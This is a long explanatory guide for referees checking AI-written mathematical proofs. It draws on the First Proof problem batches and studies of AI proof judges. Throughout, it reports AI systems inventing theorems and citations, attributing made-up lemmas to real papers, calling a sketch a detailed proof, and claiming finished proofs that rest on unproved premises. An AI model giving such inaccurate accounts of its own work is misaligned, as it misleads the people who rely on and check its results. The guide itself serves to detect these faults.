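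An author who combined the 1934 theorem with a computer search would therefore have proved only "at most ten", however far the search went. The same problem arises with other finiteness theorems. Gerd Faltings proved in 1983 that a large class of equations in two variables have only finitely many solutions in fractions, but his theorem gives no limit on the size of those solutions. When a manuscript cites a theorem to show that a list is finite and then enumerates it by computer, the referee should ask what justifies stopping the search where it did.

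An effective bound can also be too weak to finish a proof, as with the range up to 10⁻⁴⁶ in June's problem 3.

### One constant for all pairs of boxes

Problem 4 of First Proof's June batch depends almost entirely on the order of its quantifiers. Larry Guth of MIT contributed it. Let R and S be four-dimensional boxes, with side lengths R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ and S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. Suppose a piecewise smooth map sends R onto S and the boundary of R into the boundary of S, and covers S once after overlapping folds cancel. The map may stretch lengths, but it never increases the area of a surface. The task is to prove that there is one positive constant k such that, for all such boxes and maps with R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these inequalities holds:

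- R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄
- R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄

If k could depend on S, a few lines would be enough. At any point, the map stretches four perpendicular directions by factors s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ s₄. Since areas never increase, s₁s₂ is at most 1. The product s₃s₄ is no larger, so all four factors multiply to at most 1, and the map does not increase four-dimensional volume either. Because the map covers S, the volume of R is at least that of S:

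R₁R₂R₃R₄ ≥ S₁S₂S₃S₄ = √(S₂/S₃) × S₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄.

The second inequality in the problem therefore holds for every k below √(S₂/S₃). This argument allows any k below 0.1 if S₃ is 100 times S₂, but only k below 0.01 if S₃ is 10,000 times S₂. The limit on k shrinks to zero as S₃/S₂ grows, so the argument never produces one constant for all boxes. Writing "since S is fixed, let k = ½√(S₂/S₃)" would solve an easier problem, in which k may depend on S. Compactness doesn't help, because S₃/S₂ remains unbounded even after the boxes are rescaled to a standard size.

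An author may still divide the boxes into finitely many classes and find a different k for each. A smaller k makes the condition R₁ ≤ kS₁ stricter and both inequalities easier to satisfy, so the smallest k works for every class. With infinitely many classes, the constants might approach zero.

Rescaling gives a quick test of any inequality in such a proof. If we multiply every side of both boxes by c and enlarge the map to match, the map still never increases areas, so a true statement about all boxes must remain true. Both sides of the problem's first inequality grow by a factor of c². Both sides of the second grow by a factor of c⁴, because the exponents on the right (1, 1/2, 3/2 and 1) add up to 4.

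The Momus harness's submission failed this test on its first page. Abouzaid and colleagues report that it stated two inequalities whose left sides scale by c⁴ and right sides by c⁵. The ratio of the two sides therefore changes by a factor of c, so making c very large or very small reverses any such inequality between positive quantities. A referee can find this error without understanding the rest of the proof. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, since the easy comparison of volumes passes it too.

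The other three submissions needed different checks:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote the proof, mentioned earlier, that quotes essentially the statement to be proved. It attributed this invented theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Guth, and all three reviewers noticed that the paper contains no such statement.
- The UCLA harness proved only a weaker theorem, as described earlier. The comparison of volumes above shows how easily this can happen when the real difficulty lies in making the constant uniform.
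- ProofCouncil made progress beyond the published literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, but gave no reason to think that this inequality was true or easier to prove.

ProofCouncil's run on this problem cost $951, more than its run on any other, and the submission was still rejected. But the partial result was usable because the submission made clear which part was proved and which inequality remained unproved.

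Guth's problem concerns a map defined on the whole of R. Mathematicians had already solved a simpler problem, in which the map is defined only on a subset of R. Guth describes the main novelty of his proof as a way to distinguish the two problems, using what the map does to the space around certain surfaces. A submitted proof that would work just as well for a map defined on a subset probably misses the difficulty. The referee can check this by finding the line where the author uses the map on the whole of R.

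### "Everywhere" and "almost everywhere"

A proof can also lose uniformity by ignoring a small set of exceptions. A statement holds almost everywhere if the exceptions have probability zero, but whether they do depends on the probability measure. This dependence determined the outcome of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submission on June's problem 5, about whether a random process has at most one invariant measure.

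A process with two states, A and B, that never moves shows why the difference between "almost everywhere" and "everywhere" matters. The distribution that puts all its probability on A is invariant, and so is the one that puts it all on B. Consider the claim that the process, from its starting point, reaches only states that have positive probability under the first distribution. This is true almost everywhere under that distribution, because it fails only when the process starts at B, which has probability zero. If the claim held everywhere, a process starting at B would have to move to A, so the second distribution could not be invariant.

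For June's problem 5, the corresponding property is absolute continuity, which means that any set of states with probability zero under the invariant measure also has probability zero for the process at a later time. ChatGPT needed this from every starting point and cited a result for it, but that result gives it only from almost every starting point. The submission claimed to be complete, yet it used this false citation in place of a proof of what it called the "key point", that the property holds at every point.

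ProofCouncil's submission filled this gap. It first proved an estimate for the irregular term in the equation by dividing time into carefully chosen pieces. From this estimate it deduced absolute continuity with respect to the invariant measure of a simpler, linear process, and then uniqueness. All three reviewers rated the proof essentially flawless, and its intermediate result was stronger than the one in the human solution. When two manuscripts reach the same conclusion, a referee should look for the step where each one fills this gap.

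A common error is to use a result that holds for almost every x in a proof that needs it for every x. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a prompt for AI reviewers that uses this error as an example of a properly described defect.

Averages carry a similar risk, because a small average error can hide large errors at a few objects. A badly chosen average can even make a bound nearly meaningless. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a draft formal proof about strategies for answering questions. The draft's average put all its weight on one default question, so a strategy could fail on almost every other question and still satisfy the bound. A referee who sees "on average" or "with high probability" should write down which objects the average covers and how much weight each receives.

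### Testing the extremes

Rescaling and testing extreme objects require only the statement of the bound, so a referee can do both before reading the proof. The useful extremes are those where the family stops being compact, as when a parameter approaches an excluded endpoint, a ratio of lengths grows without limit, two points merge, or the dimension increases. The referee should take several objects approaching each extreme and calculate the constant the bound would need for each one. In the table for xⁿ, the required n grows roughly tenfold each time x moves ten times closer to 1, a strong sign that no single n works for every x.

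Constants that seem to level off are less informative. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N grows without bound, but it is only about 14.4 when N is a million and 21.3 when N is a billion, and it doesn't reach 100 until N is about 1.5 × 10⁴³. Numerical tests can expose a false uniform bound, but a bound that passes them still needs a proof.

Even if the tests find nothing, the referee has to follow each constant through the proof. Searching the manuscript for "fixed", "sufficiently large", "by compactness" and "absolute constant" finds many of the places where a constant's dependencies can be left out. At each one, the referee should write down what the author has already chosen and what may still vary. If that is unclear, the referee can reasonably ask the author to restate the lemma with every constant's dependencies in brackets, and to give a numerical value for any threshold that a computer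 check has to reach.

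## Checking that local arguments fit together

Constructions, like constants, can be right near every point and still fail for the whole space. The pieces an author builds near different points may disagree where they meet, so that they do not form one global object.

Square roots on the unit circle show how local choices can fail to fit together. Each point e^(iθ) on the circle has two square roots, e^(iθ/2) and −e^(iθ/2). On a short arc, an author can pick one root and follow it continuously. But as θ goes from 0 to 360°, the point e^(iθ) returns to 1 while the root e^(iθ/2) changes from 1 to −1.

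No other choice of square root avoids the jump. Suppose s is a continuous square root on the whole circle. The ratio of s(e^(iθ)) to e^(iθ/2) is always 1 or −1 and varies continuously with θ, so it is constant from 0 to 360°. But s has the same value at both ends, while e^(iθ/2) changes sign, so the ratio changes sign, which is a contradiction.

### When local pieces agree

Suppose three arcs A, B and C cover the circle and overlap slightly at their ends. If we choose a root on A, match B to A, and then match C to B, C and A disagree where they meet. Changing the sign on B leaves that disagreement and adds two more, with A and with C. Changing the sign on any arc affects both its overlaps, so the number of disagreements stays odd and never reaches zero.

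Local functions fit together into one function if every two of them are equal wherever their regions overlap. For functions, places where three regions overlap need no separate check.

Local descriptions in different coordinates can differ, but the author has to give the change of coordinates on each double overlap. On a triple overlap with coordinates A, B and C, changing from A to B and then from B to C must give the same result as changing directly from A to C. If the changes from A to B and from B to C are rotations by 30° and 40°, the change from A to C must be a rotation by 70°.

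If these conditions hold, the pieces join into one object, but it may still be impossible to make a consistent choice over the whole object. For example, the three arcs on the circle have no point in common, so the triple condition holds automatically, yet there is no global square root.

A missing agreement check can also cause a classification to omit an object. Three paper strips, for example, can be joined into a closed band, with each joint either straight or flipped. Turning one strip over changes both its joints, so only the parity of the number of flips matters. If we ignore how the band sits in space, an even number gives an ordinary loop and an odd number gives a Möbius band. The two look the same over any short stretch, but concluding from this that every such band is an ordinary loop would leave the Möbius band out of the classification.

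### Smoothing a surface with corners

Question 8 of First Proof's February batch, by Mohammed Abouzaid, is about surfaces in four-dimensional space, viewed as the product of two planes. A surface is Lagrangian if, for every patch of it, the signed areas of the patch's projections onto the two planes add up to zero. The question is whether a surface made of finitely many flat Lagrangian polygons, with exactly four meeting at every vertex, always has a Lagrangian smoothing. This is a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that approaches the original and whose members are related by a Hamiltonian isotopy, a type of motion that preserves the sum of the two signed areas for every patch.

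For example, given a unit square in each plane, the points whose shadow in each plane lies on the outline of that plane's square form a torus with 16 flat faces, four at each vertex. Every face is the product of two edges, one from each square, so both its shadows are line segments with zero area.

Rounding the corners of both squares gives another Lagrangian surface, because the product of any two curves is Lagrangian. But if each corner becomes roughly a quarter circle of radius r, the area inside each square falls to about 1 − (4 − π)r², which is 0.9914 for r = 0.1 and 0.9979 for r = 0.05. A Hamiltonian isotopy cannot change this area, so these surfaces do not form a valid family. The curves must also bulge outwards to regain the lost area. Each corner looks correctly rounded, so a reviewer can find the error only by computing the area inside the whole loop.

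According to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, who summarise Abouzaid's comments, the AI proof correctly showed that a smoothing exists near every vertex. It then used a change of coordinates to put each neighbourhood into standard position, but did not show that these changes were compatible where the neighbourhoods overlap. Abouzaid considered such a gap especially insidious because the proof looks complete. A referee who reads line by line finds correct local steps and has to notice that the compatibility argument is missing.

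The answer to the question is yes. Abouzaid and colleagues published his solution with the others, and much of it is about the missing argument. The method can be illustrated with the corner in the plane formed by the positive x- and y-axes. Every line of slope 1 meets the corner exactly once, so in coordinates along and across these lines the corner is the graph of |t|. To round the corner, we add a correction that makes |t| smooth. Lines of any other positive slope would also work. In four dimensions, a Lagrangian plane replaces the direction of the lines, and the planes chosen at different vertices usually differ.

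| Local choice | What it must agree with | Why agreement is possible |
|---|---|---|
| a plane at each vertex | nothing, since vertices lie apart | no overlap |
| planes along each edge | the planes at both ends | the allowed planes form a contractible set |
| planes across each face | the planes along its edges | the allowed planes form a contractible set |
| a smoothing correction on each region | the corrections on neighbouring regions | a weighted average is also a smoothing correction |

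A contractible set has no gaps or holes. Because the set has no gaps, the author can gradually turn the plane at one end of an edge into the plane at the other. Extending the planes across a face also requires that the set have no holes, because the planes around the boundary are already fixed and the author has to fill in the middle. The square root problem already fails on edges, since the two roots of a number are separate points.

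The weights in the last row must add up to 1. For example, if adding either f₁ or f₂ to |t| gives a smooth function, so does adding their average, which has weights 1/2 and 1/2. Adding both in full, with weights 1 and 1, leaves a corner at t = 0, because |t| + f₁ + f₂ is a smooth function minus |t|.

### Later AI answers to question 8

In *Research Report*, Alfieri and Novak (2026) describe a six-day attempt with ChatGPT 5.2. One team explored the question with the model, while another used Gemini to help look for faults in ChatGPT's arguments. None of the participants specialised in such surfaces.

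They first smoothed the edges away from the vertices, where the edges are separate and can be smoothed independently. ChatGPT's argument for this step looked correct at first, but the checkers rated it as nonsense and wrote their own. They then had to fill a hole around each vertex with a smooth Lagrangian disc that fits the rest of the surface along its rim. ChatGPT supplied only a conjecture about two numbers that describe the rim, and nobody had time to verify it. Alfieri and Novak list three remaining gaps, two of which concern how the smoothed edges meet the vertex region.

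ChatGPT also proposed a compatibility test that could never fail. The test used a function fᵢ on each face, determined up to an added constant, and recorded the jump across each edge. Around a vertex where four faces meet, the jumps are f₂ − f₁, f₃ − f₂, f₄ − f₃ and f₁ − f₄, which always add up to zero. ChatGPT repeatedly claimed that this total could identify vertices that cannot be smoothed. When a manuscript reports that a compatibility condition holds, the referee should ask what would make it fail.

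OpenAI's answer, dated 13 February, contains an argument for the overlaps. Suppose the point (q, p) moves along a rounded corner. In coordinates (x, y, pₓ, p_y), where x measures position along an edge, the surface near one end of that edge is (x, κq, 0, p/κ) for some constant κ. Because κ may differ at the other end, the argument lets it change gradually along the edge.

This simple blend is Lagrangian near both ends but generally not in between. To fix this, the answer replaces the third coordinate, 0, with −κ′pq/κ, up to a sign that depends on the edge, where κ′ is the rate at which κ changes. The signed areas of the shadows then cancel. Near the ends κ is constant, so the extra term vanishes and the strip still fits the vertex pieces. The rounded corner also crosses to the outside of the original corner, so that the area gained equals the area lost.

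This argument addresses the compatibility gap between vertices and edges, but OpenAI published its attempts without referee reports. The expert verdict on Aletheia's solution, mentioned earlier, was divided but favourable, and it is the best evidence that an AI system has answered the question correctly.

### Combining several partial results

In Problem 10 of the June batch, the arguments must fit together in a different way. Each vertex of a finite graph has its own von Neumann algebra. In the combined algebra, elements from different vertices commute if the vertices are joined, with no such relation otherwise. The graph is irreducible, meaning that its vertices cannot be split into two groups with every vertex in one joined to every vertex in the other. The task is to prove that, under some further conditions, the combined algebra is "properly proximal", a technical property concerning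 its behaviour at infinity.

Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zhiyuan Yang call their method a "patching" argument. The star of a vertex consists of that vertex and its neighbours. They first prove the property relative to the algebras of the stars, which roughly means ignoring what happens along those algebras. They then have to show that this leaves out nothing important.

For comparison, a set of points in ordinary space can stay within distance 1 of both the xy-plane and the xz-plane and still extend forever along the x-axis, which lies in both planes. If the set also stays within distance 1 of the yz-plane, it must be bounded, because the three planes have only one point in common.

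For the graph, the check takes one line. A vertex in every star would be joined to all the others, so it could form a group of its own and the graph would not be irreducible. The check for the algebras takes much more work. The contributors prove that certain projections, one for each piece, commute and that their common part consists only of the compact operators, which proper proximality ignores. They describe this step as subtler than the first. A similar proof for groups already existed, but they warn that arguments about groups do not always carry over to von Neumann algebras.

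None of the four submissions completed the proof, according to the editors' summaries published by Abouzaid and colleagues:

- A referee found that ProofCouncil's definition of a boundary piece, the kind of object the second step combines, left out a necessary structure, and that the related calculations were confusing and unjustified.
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on the unexplained citation described earlier for its main technical result, and two of its lemmas still needed correct proofs.
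- The UCLA harness did not address the problem that was set, so it never reached this step.
- Momus invented a definition of proper proximality and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept for such algebras. Its strategy was therefore unrelated to the problem.

The editors rejected the last two but did not say whether the result missing from ChatGPT's proof was the step that combines the local arguments. A referee should therefore ask for a full proof of that step, even when the outline is sound.

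### Checking the overlaps

The referee can begin by listing every local choice, as in the table for question 8. Searching for phrases such as "near each point", "locally" and "choose coordinates" helps to find them. For each choice, the list should give the region where it applies and the other regions that region meets.

Next, the referee should mark every change of coordinates. An author can put any one vertex into standard position without losing generality, but doing so usually moves the next vertex out of standard position. The proof therefore needs an argument for any claim like "we may assume that every vertex is in standard position."

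The author should then show that the local constructions agree on each overlap. If the proof takes weighted averages, the referee should check that an average still has the required property. Averaging works for the smoothing corrections above, but it can fail for square roots, since 1 and −1 are square roots of 1 and their average, 0, is not. If each region has its own constant, the checks for uniform bounds also apply.

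Finally, the referee can try the gluing argument on a case where gluing is known to fail. If every step would also work for the square root on the circle, the argument proves something false. This test catches arguments that overlook gaps in the set of allowed choices, but the referee needs a second test for holes. On a sphere, one can choose a tangent direction continuously over any small patch, but not over the whole sphere. The possible directions at each point form a circle, which has a hole but no gaps. An argument that only shows how to turn one choice gradually into another would therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

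## Checking premises and citations

Every proof uses results that its author doesn't prove, and a referee has to check these premises as well as the argument built on them. Suppose a manuscript claims that the whole numbers n above 1 for which n divides 2ⁿ − 2 are exactly the primes. The realisation half follows from Fermat's little theorem, which shows that every prime has the property. For completeness, the author also needs the premise that no other number has it. An unproved premise like this can enter the proof in three ways. The author may:

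- cite a paper that doesn't exist;
- cite Fermat's theorem, which is real but assumes that n is prime;
- write "it is well known that no other number has this property".

The premise that an integer n > 1 is prime whenever it divides 2ⁿ − 2 is false. Since 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 = 3 × 341, 341 divides 2¹⁰ − 1. It therefore also divides 2³⁴⁰ − 1 and 2³⁴¹ − 2, but it isn't prime, because 341 = 11 × 31. This is the smallest counterexample, so a referee who tested every n from 2 to 300 would find nothing wrong.

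A literature search shows that the paper cited in the first version does not exist. The second version misuses Fermat's theorem, which is real, so a referee discovers the error only by reading what the theorem assumes. The third version cites nothing, so checking citations cannot reveal its error.

### Invented sources

In Question 5 of First Proof's February batch, Andrew Blumberg asks for a definition and a theorem in equivariant topology, the study of spaces together with their symmetries. Abouzaid and colleagues report that several AI runs cited nonexistent lemmas from work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. One run invented a paper and attributed the result to it. The best answers stated the definition and the theorem essentially correctly and followed the outline of a real paper by Hill and Yarnall. So an invented source means that the manuscript hasn't proved its theorem, though the theorem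 may still be true.

An invented lemma attributed to a real paper is harder to catch than an invented paper, because the title, authors and year are all genuine. In June's problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a made-up theorem to a real paper. The referee has to open the cited paper and look for the lemma, which takes a minute if the manuscript gives the lemma's number but can take an afternoon otherwise. First Proof asked for precise statement numbers in February, and referees can ask authors for them too.

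A real source can also state the right result without proving it. Question 1 of the February batch came from Martin Hairer, who had posted a very short sketch of the proof in a note on his homepage. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof. A referee who checked only that the note exists and states the result would have accepted the citation.

In a separate project, Bui-Thanh found that some references suggested by AI systems did not exist and others did not support the claims attributed to them. He now follows any AI literature search with an independent one.

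### Real theorems used outside their hypotheses

Problem 2 of the June batch is based on a theorem about paper Möbius bands. Richard Schwartz proved that a strip of paper can be twisted into such a band only if its length is more than √3 (about 1.73) times its width. The theorem depends on the paper bending but not stretching.

For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface made of flat triangles that change shape. In each triangle, the edge on the boundary of the strip becomes shorter and the other two become longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the Momus harness simply applied Schwartz's theorem, as though it covered every band made of straight lines. Comparing the hypotheses one by one shows why this fails:

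| Schwartz's theorem requires | Problem 2 has | Match |
|---|---|---|
| a flat Möbius band | a flat Möbius band | yes |
| no self-crossing in space | no self-crossing in space | yes |
| a smooth surface | flat triangles that can meet at creases | no |
| unchanged lengths | edges that shrink or grow | no |

The theorem Momus needed was essentially the statement it had to prove. Its citation of Schwartz's paper looks convincing because the paper is real and relevant and contains the number √3. The other three systems adapted Schwartz's proof to the new surfaces instead of citing his result, and all three passed.

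Question 7 of the February batch has two more examples. Shmuel Weinberger asked whether certain infinite groups can come from a compact manifold of a particular kind. Some AI-written proofs relied on a version of the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem. The classical theorem assigns a number to each continuous map from a compact space to itself, and if that number isn't zero, the map leaves some point where it is. The version in the AI-written proofs also covered the infinite line, which isn't compact. This version is false, because sliding the line one unit to the right moves every point, but the map's number, as these proofs defined it, is −1.

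Other proofs used a rule about the Euler characteristic, which is V − E + F for a polyhedron. If one finite space covers another twice, the covering space has twice the Euler characteristic. For example, a sphere covers the projective plane twice, and their Euler characteristics are 2 and 1. Weinberger pointed out that the rule can fail for infinite spaces, and described a space that covers another twice although both have Euler characteristic 1.

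A special case can mislead in the same way, since it is a theorem with an extra hypothesis. In June's problem 8, ProofCouncil presented as known that a certain formula always produces a "flag of valuated matroids", a nested sequence of matroids with compatible numbers attached. The general fact isn't in the literature, and the one relevant reference proves only a special case. A referee who opened that reference would have found a correct theorem about the right objects, and would have had to notice that it covers fewer cases than the proof needs.

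### Claims that the author calls standard

Hairer's question 1 shows how a false premise can persist without any citation. It is about the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution on random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Two such measures are *equivalent* if the same events have probability zero under both. They are *mutually singular* if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. For example, over endless tosses, the share of heads tends to 50% for a fair coin and 51% for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The probability distributions of the two sequences of tosses are therefore mutually singular, although no finite number of tosses can tell the coins apart with certainty.

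Hairer asked whether adding a fixed smooth function to every field turns the Φ⁴₃ measure into an equivalent one. It does not, because the original and shifted measures are mutually singular. But some AI answers took as a premise that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the free field measure. They then argued correctly:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field measure, so the two remain equivalent after both are shifted.
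2. The shifted free field measure is equivalent to the original free field measure.
3. The shifted Φ⁴₃ measure is therefore equivalent to the original Φ⁴₃ measure.

The only error is the premise in the first step. The Φ⁴ measure and the free field measure are equivalent in two dimensions but mutually singular in three. A referee who checked only whether each line follows from the previous ones would have approved the argument.

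Banerjee and Bhattacharjee later gave the same question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. In one run it made the same false claim and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." It gave no derivation or citation for the claim, so looking up its references would not have helped.

In question 2 of the February batch, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro relied on what it called a "standard Howe-vector existence result". Paul Nelson, who set the question, noted that this result is never true. The proof needed a function V that is zero outside a small region, but multiplying the input of V by a scalar always multiplies its value by some nonzero number. Similarly, if f(2x) = −f(x) for every x and f(1) isn't zero, then f can't be zero at 2, 4, 8 or any later power of two.

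Nelson had a good way of finding the error. He knew the strategy could not work even in the simplest case, n = 1, so the proof had to contain a false statement. He then looked for the first place where the proof claimed more about V than is generally true.

At the crucial step of June's problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro appealed to standard arguments and added irrelevant citations. The citations make the step look better supported than the words "well known" would, but they add no evidence.

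The word "standard" is not by itself a sign of error. ProofCouncil's solution to June's problem 9 described some results from recent papers as standard. The results were correct and the papers were in the bibliography, so the solution needed only minor revisions.

### Citation faults in the June batch

The June referees flagged problems with references or attribution in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. Eleven lacked a needed reference, eight had an incorrect one (wrong, invented, or not supporting the claim), and four had both faults. The editors' summary also describes a theorem that ChatGPT invented in problem 4, which brings the total to 24. The next table includes this case and compares the faults with the editors' verdicts.

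| Verdict | Solutions | Missing reference only | Incorrect reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 17 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Major revisions or rejected | 22 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Incorrect references appear in three of the 17 passing solutions and ten of the 22 others. Missing references on their own are more common among the passing solutions. This makes sense, because omitting a credit doesn't make a true result false, although it may lead to a dispute. An incorrect reference more often means that a premise has no proof.

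An incorrect reference can be harmless. ChatGPT's solution to problem 2 credited a smooth Möbius band to Sadowsky, whose construction is less smooth than the argument required. Halpern and Weaver had published a suitable one in 1977, so replacing the reference repaired the proof. ProofCouncil's citation in problem 8 has no such replacement. A referee who finds an incorrect reference should therefore check whether a correct one exists.

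The number of citation faults is a poor measure of a system's quality, because a system that cites little has few opportunities to cite incorrectly. ChatGPT on its own had citation problems in nine of its ten solutions, ProofCouncil in six of nine and the UCLA harness in five of ten. Momus had them in only four of ten, although nine of its solutions failed. One of the failed solutions had no bibliography and a single citation, to the wrong paper.

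The harnesses had tried to check their citations, and the two built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did somewhat better than the model alone. Web access does not solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra had web search in the October test, yet most of its solutions still had inadequate citations. First Proof reports that the leading models now cite the literature substantially better than before, but it is hard to say how much better because the problems and the scoring rules changed between June and October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in mathematics, warns against pooling the two batches for this reason.

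### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested whether checking citations is enough. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer February's questions 1, 2 and 5 three times each, and lost one run to a usage limit. None of the eight proofs was correct.

Their first tool extracted 22 citations and searched an online preprint archive for each one. It counted a citation as matched if one of the top three results shared an author's surname or at least half the words of the title. Sixteen citations matched and six were inconclusive. The audit did not confirm that any citation was invented.

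A match under this rule is weak evidence. One citation of a real work in number theory matched a paper on gravitational waves because the two share an author's surname. Another matched even though it gave Ravenel the wrong initials. The tool never checks whether the cited work contains the claim. An inconclusive result is also weak evidence, since a real book or article may be missing from the archive.

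One of the researchers read the proofs and found that each relied on at least one claim without adequate support. In one answer to question 2, for example, the model called a property of a certain function a "fundamental result". It then assumed effectively the opposite of what the question required, and so reached the wrong answer.

The second tool looks for such claims by searching for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument", "clearly" and "follows immediately". Another AI model then judges whether each matching sentence makes an important claim without support. The tool flagged five sentences, all correctly, in four of the eight proofs.

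The other four proofs contained no telltale phrase where they failed. In one, the model applied a real theorem about an integral to an integral with an extra factor, which was what the question was about. In two others, it applied classical results in a more general setting without checking that they still hold there. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that checking the hypotheses of each named theorem against the setting of the proof would have caught three of the four.

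ChatGPT's paragraph in problem 8 would probably have passed both tools' checks. The works it cites are real, so the first tool would have found nothing wrong. The second might have picked out the phrase "standard arguments", but its AI judge is instructed to clear any sentence that has a citation.

The audit is too small to show how common these faults are. All eight proofs came from one model, and stronger models invented sources for question 5, so the relative frequency of the faults may depend on the model or the choice of questions. A single reader decided which claims lacked support, and nobody checked those decisions independently. All five of the tool's flags were correct, but a tool that was right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Since none of the proofs was correct, the audit cannot show how often the tool would wrongly flag a sound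 proof.

Looking up citations cannot catch a claim that has none, and searching for suspicious phrases cannot catch a theorem misapplied in ordinary wording.

### Working through the premises

The referee should begin by listing the premises the proof depends on. The easiest way is to read the proof backwards from its conclusion and note whether each statement has a proof in the manuscript, a citation, or neither. For the AI answers to Hairer's question, the list would have included two important premises: the equivalence of the Φ⁴₃ and free field measures, and the effect of a shift on the free field. Neither follows from anything earlier in the argument, so each needs a source or a proof.

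Next, the referee should open each cited source at the exact theorem and confirm that it contains a proof, or at least points to one. This check is useful with human writing too. For example, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee quote the words "fundamental result" when describing First Proof's own account of question 1. That account mentions the false premise but doesn't contain those words, which appear in one of their Gemini runs.

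The next step is to check the hypotheses. A table like the one for Schwartz's theorem, with one row for each condition, is enough. Authors often state conditions such as "compact", "finite", "smooth" and the dimension once at the start of a paper and leave them out of the theorem, so the referee should check these with particular care and read the source's conventions as well as the theorem. The referee should compare the conclusion in the same way, including words such as "almost".

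It helps to ask whether each premise stated without proof is as hard to prove as the main theorem. If the theorem follows from the premise in a few lines, nearly all the difficulty lies in the premise. For instance, the lemma that ChatGPT cited in June's problem 3 would imply a form of an open conjecture. If such a lemma were in the literature, experts would probably know about it.

A short derivation from a hard theorem can still be legitimate. Milojević and Sudakov's own solution to that problem relies on a difficult theorem of Pokrovskiy, and their main contribution was to notice the connection. Their derivation is legitimate because Pokrovskiy's theorem exists and its hypotheses hold where they use it, which a referee can establish only by reading the theorem.

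Sometimes a known example rules out a whole approach. The AI-written proofs for Weinberger's question 7 were meant to show that no manifold of the required kind exists, and they used only two general properties of such manifolds. A paper by Fowler describes spaces that have both properties, in the form these proofs needed, and whose groups are of the kind in question. Every proof that uses nothing else must therefore contain an error, and Weinberger could say so before finding the false lemma. The referee should list everything the proof uses about its objects and look for an example that satisfies all of it but not the conclusion.

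The referee should read the shortest paragraphs most closely, particularly where an expert would expect a long argument. In problem 8, a referee who expected the verification to be the hardest step would have skipped the pages of easy material and gone straight to ChatGPT's vague paragraph.

A journal referee can name the premise, explain why the cited source doesn't establish it, and ask the author for a proof. With ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8, the experts looked for the missing proof themselves, but a referee doesn't have to.

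## Using AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can pass a flawed proof or raise a false alarm about a sound one. A referee needs to know how often it makes each mistake before relying on it, because a reviewer can avoid either one entirely by rejecting every proof or accepting every proof.

### From one judge to a separate search for errors

In the simplest design, a single model reads the problem and the whole proof, then answers "pass" or "reject". Its answer can change from run to run, so many developers use voting instead. For example, the model judges the proof 16 times, and the proof fails if enough runs reject it. The threshold may be a majority, a single vote, or all 16 votes. A single-vote threshold catches more errors than a majority but raises more false alarms, and requiring all 16 has the opposite effect.

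Extra votes soon stop helping. If a model objects to a flawed proof and a sound proof in 30% of its readings of each, no threshold can separate the two, and more votes only give a more precise estimate of that rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With false alarms limited to at most 5%, the model rejected 41.4% of flawed contest proofs using 16 votes and 39.7% using 64.

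Their own system, OSVerify, separates the search for errors from the decision about them:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each part again. This gives up to seven texts to examine: the whole proof, its two parts and their four subparts.
2. For each text, an "error proposer" lists possible errors. It also sees the problem and the full proof, so it has the definitions that stand elsewhere. It must quote the faulty passage, explain what is wrong and trace the effect on the conclusion.
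3. An "error validator" receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
4. The system rejects the proof if any one error collects enough "substantial" labels.

The design relies on the idea that checking a named error is easier than finding one. One contest problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. An AI-written solution contained the claim that every cut must then run right across the rectangle, leaving parallel strips. A reader can easily miss this claim among the other steps, but once somebody points to it, a drawing is enough to refute it. Suppose a square is cut in half horizontally, and then only the lower half is cut vertically. The pieces are not parallel strips, yet no three share a corner, because the vertical cut meets the upper rectangle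 in the middle of its side.

Human experts had originally labelled this solution as valid. When Nie and colleagues re-examined the test set, they changed five of the 42 "valid" labels, including this one.

They also compared the two tasks on solutions to First Proof's first two batches. The model gave a randomly chosen flawed proof a higher error score than a randomly chosen valid one about 68% of the time. It ranked a real error report above an unfounded one about 90% of the time. However, GPT-6 Astra, not a human expert, decided which error reports were real.

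### Flawed proofs that pass

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI judges with human experts. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from ten fields, at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. Seven AI judges then marked the same proofs. One of them, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written some of the proofs.

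The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, but they disagreed on about a fifth of all the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, and these mistakes partly cancel in the total. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

The gap between the judges' average scores and the experts' varied by field. A plus sign in the table means the judge's average was higher than the experts'.

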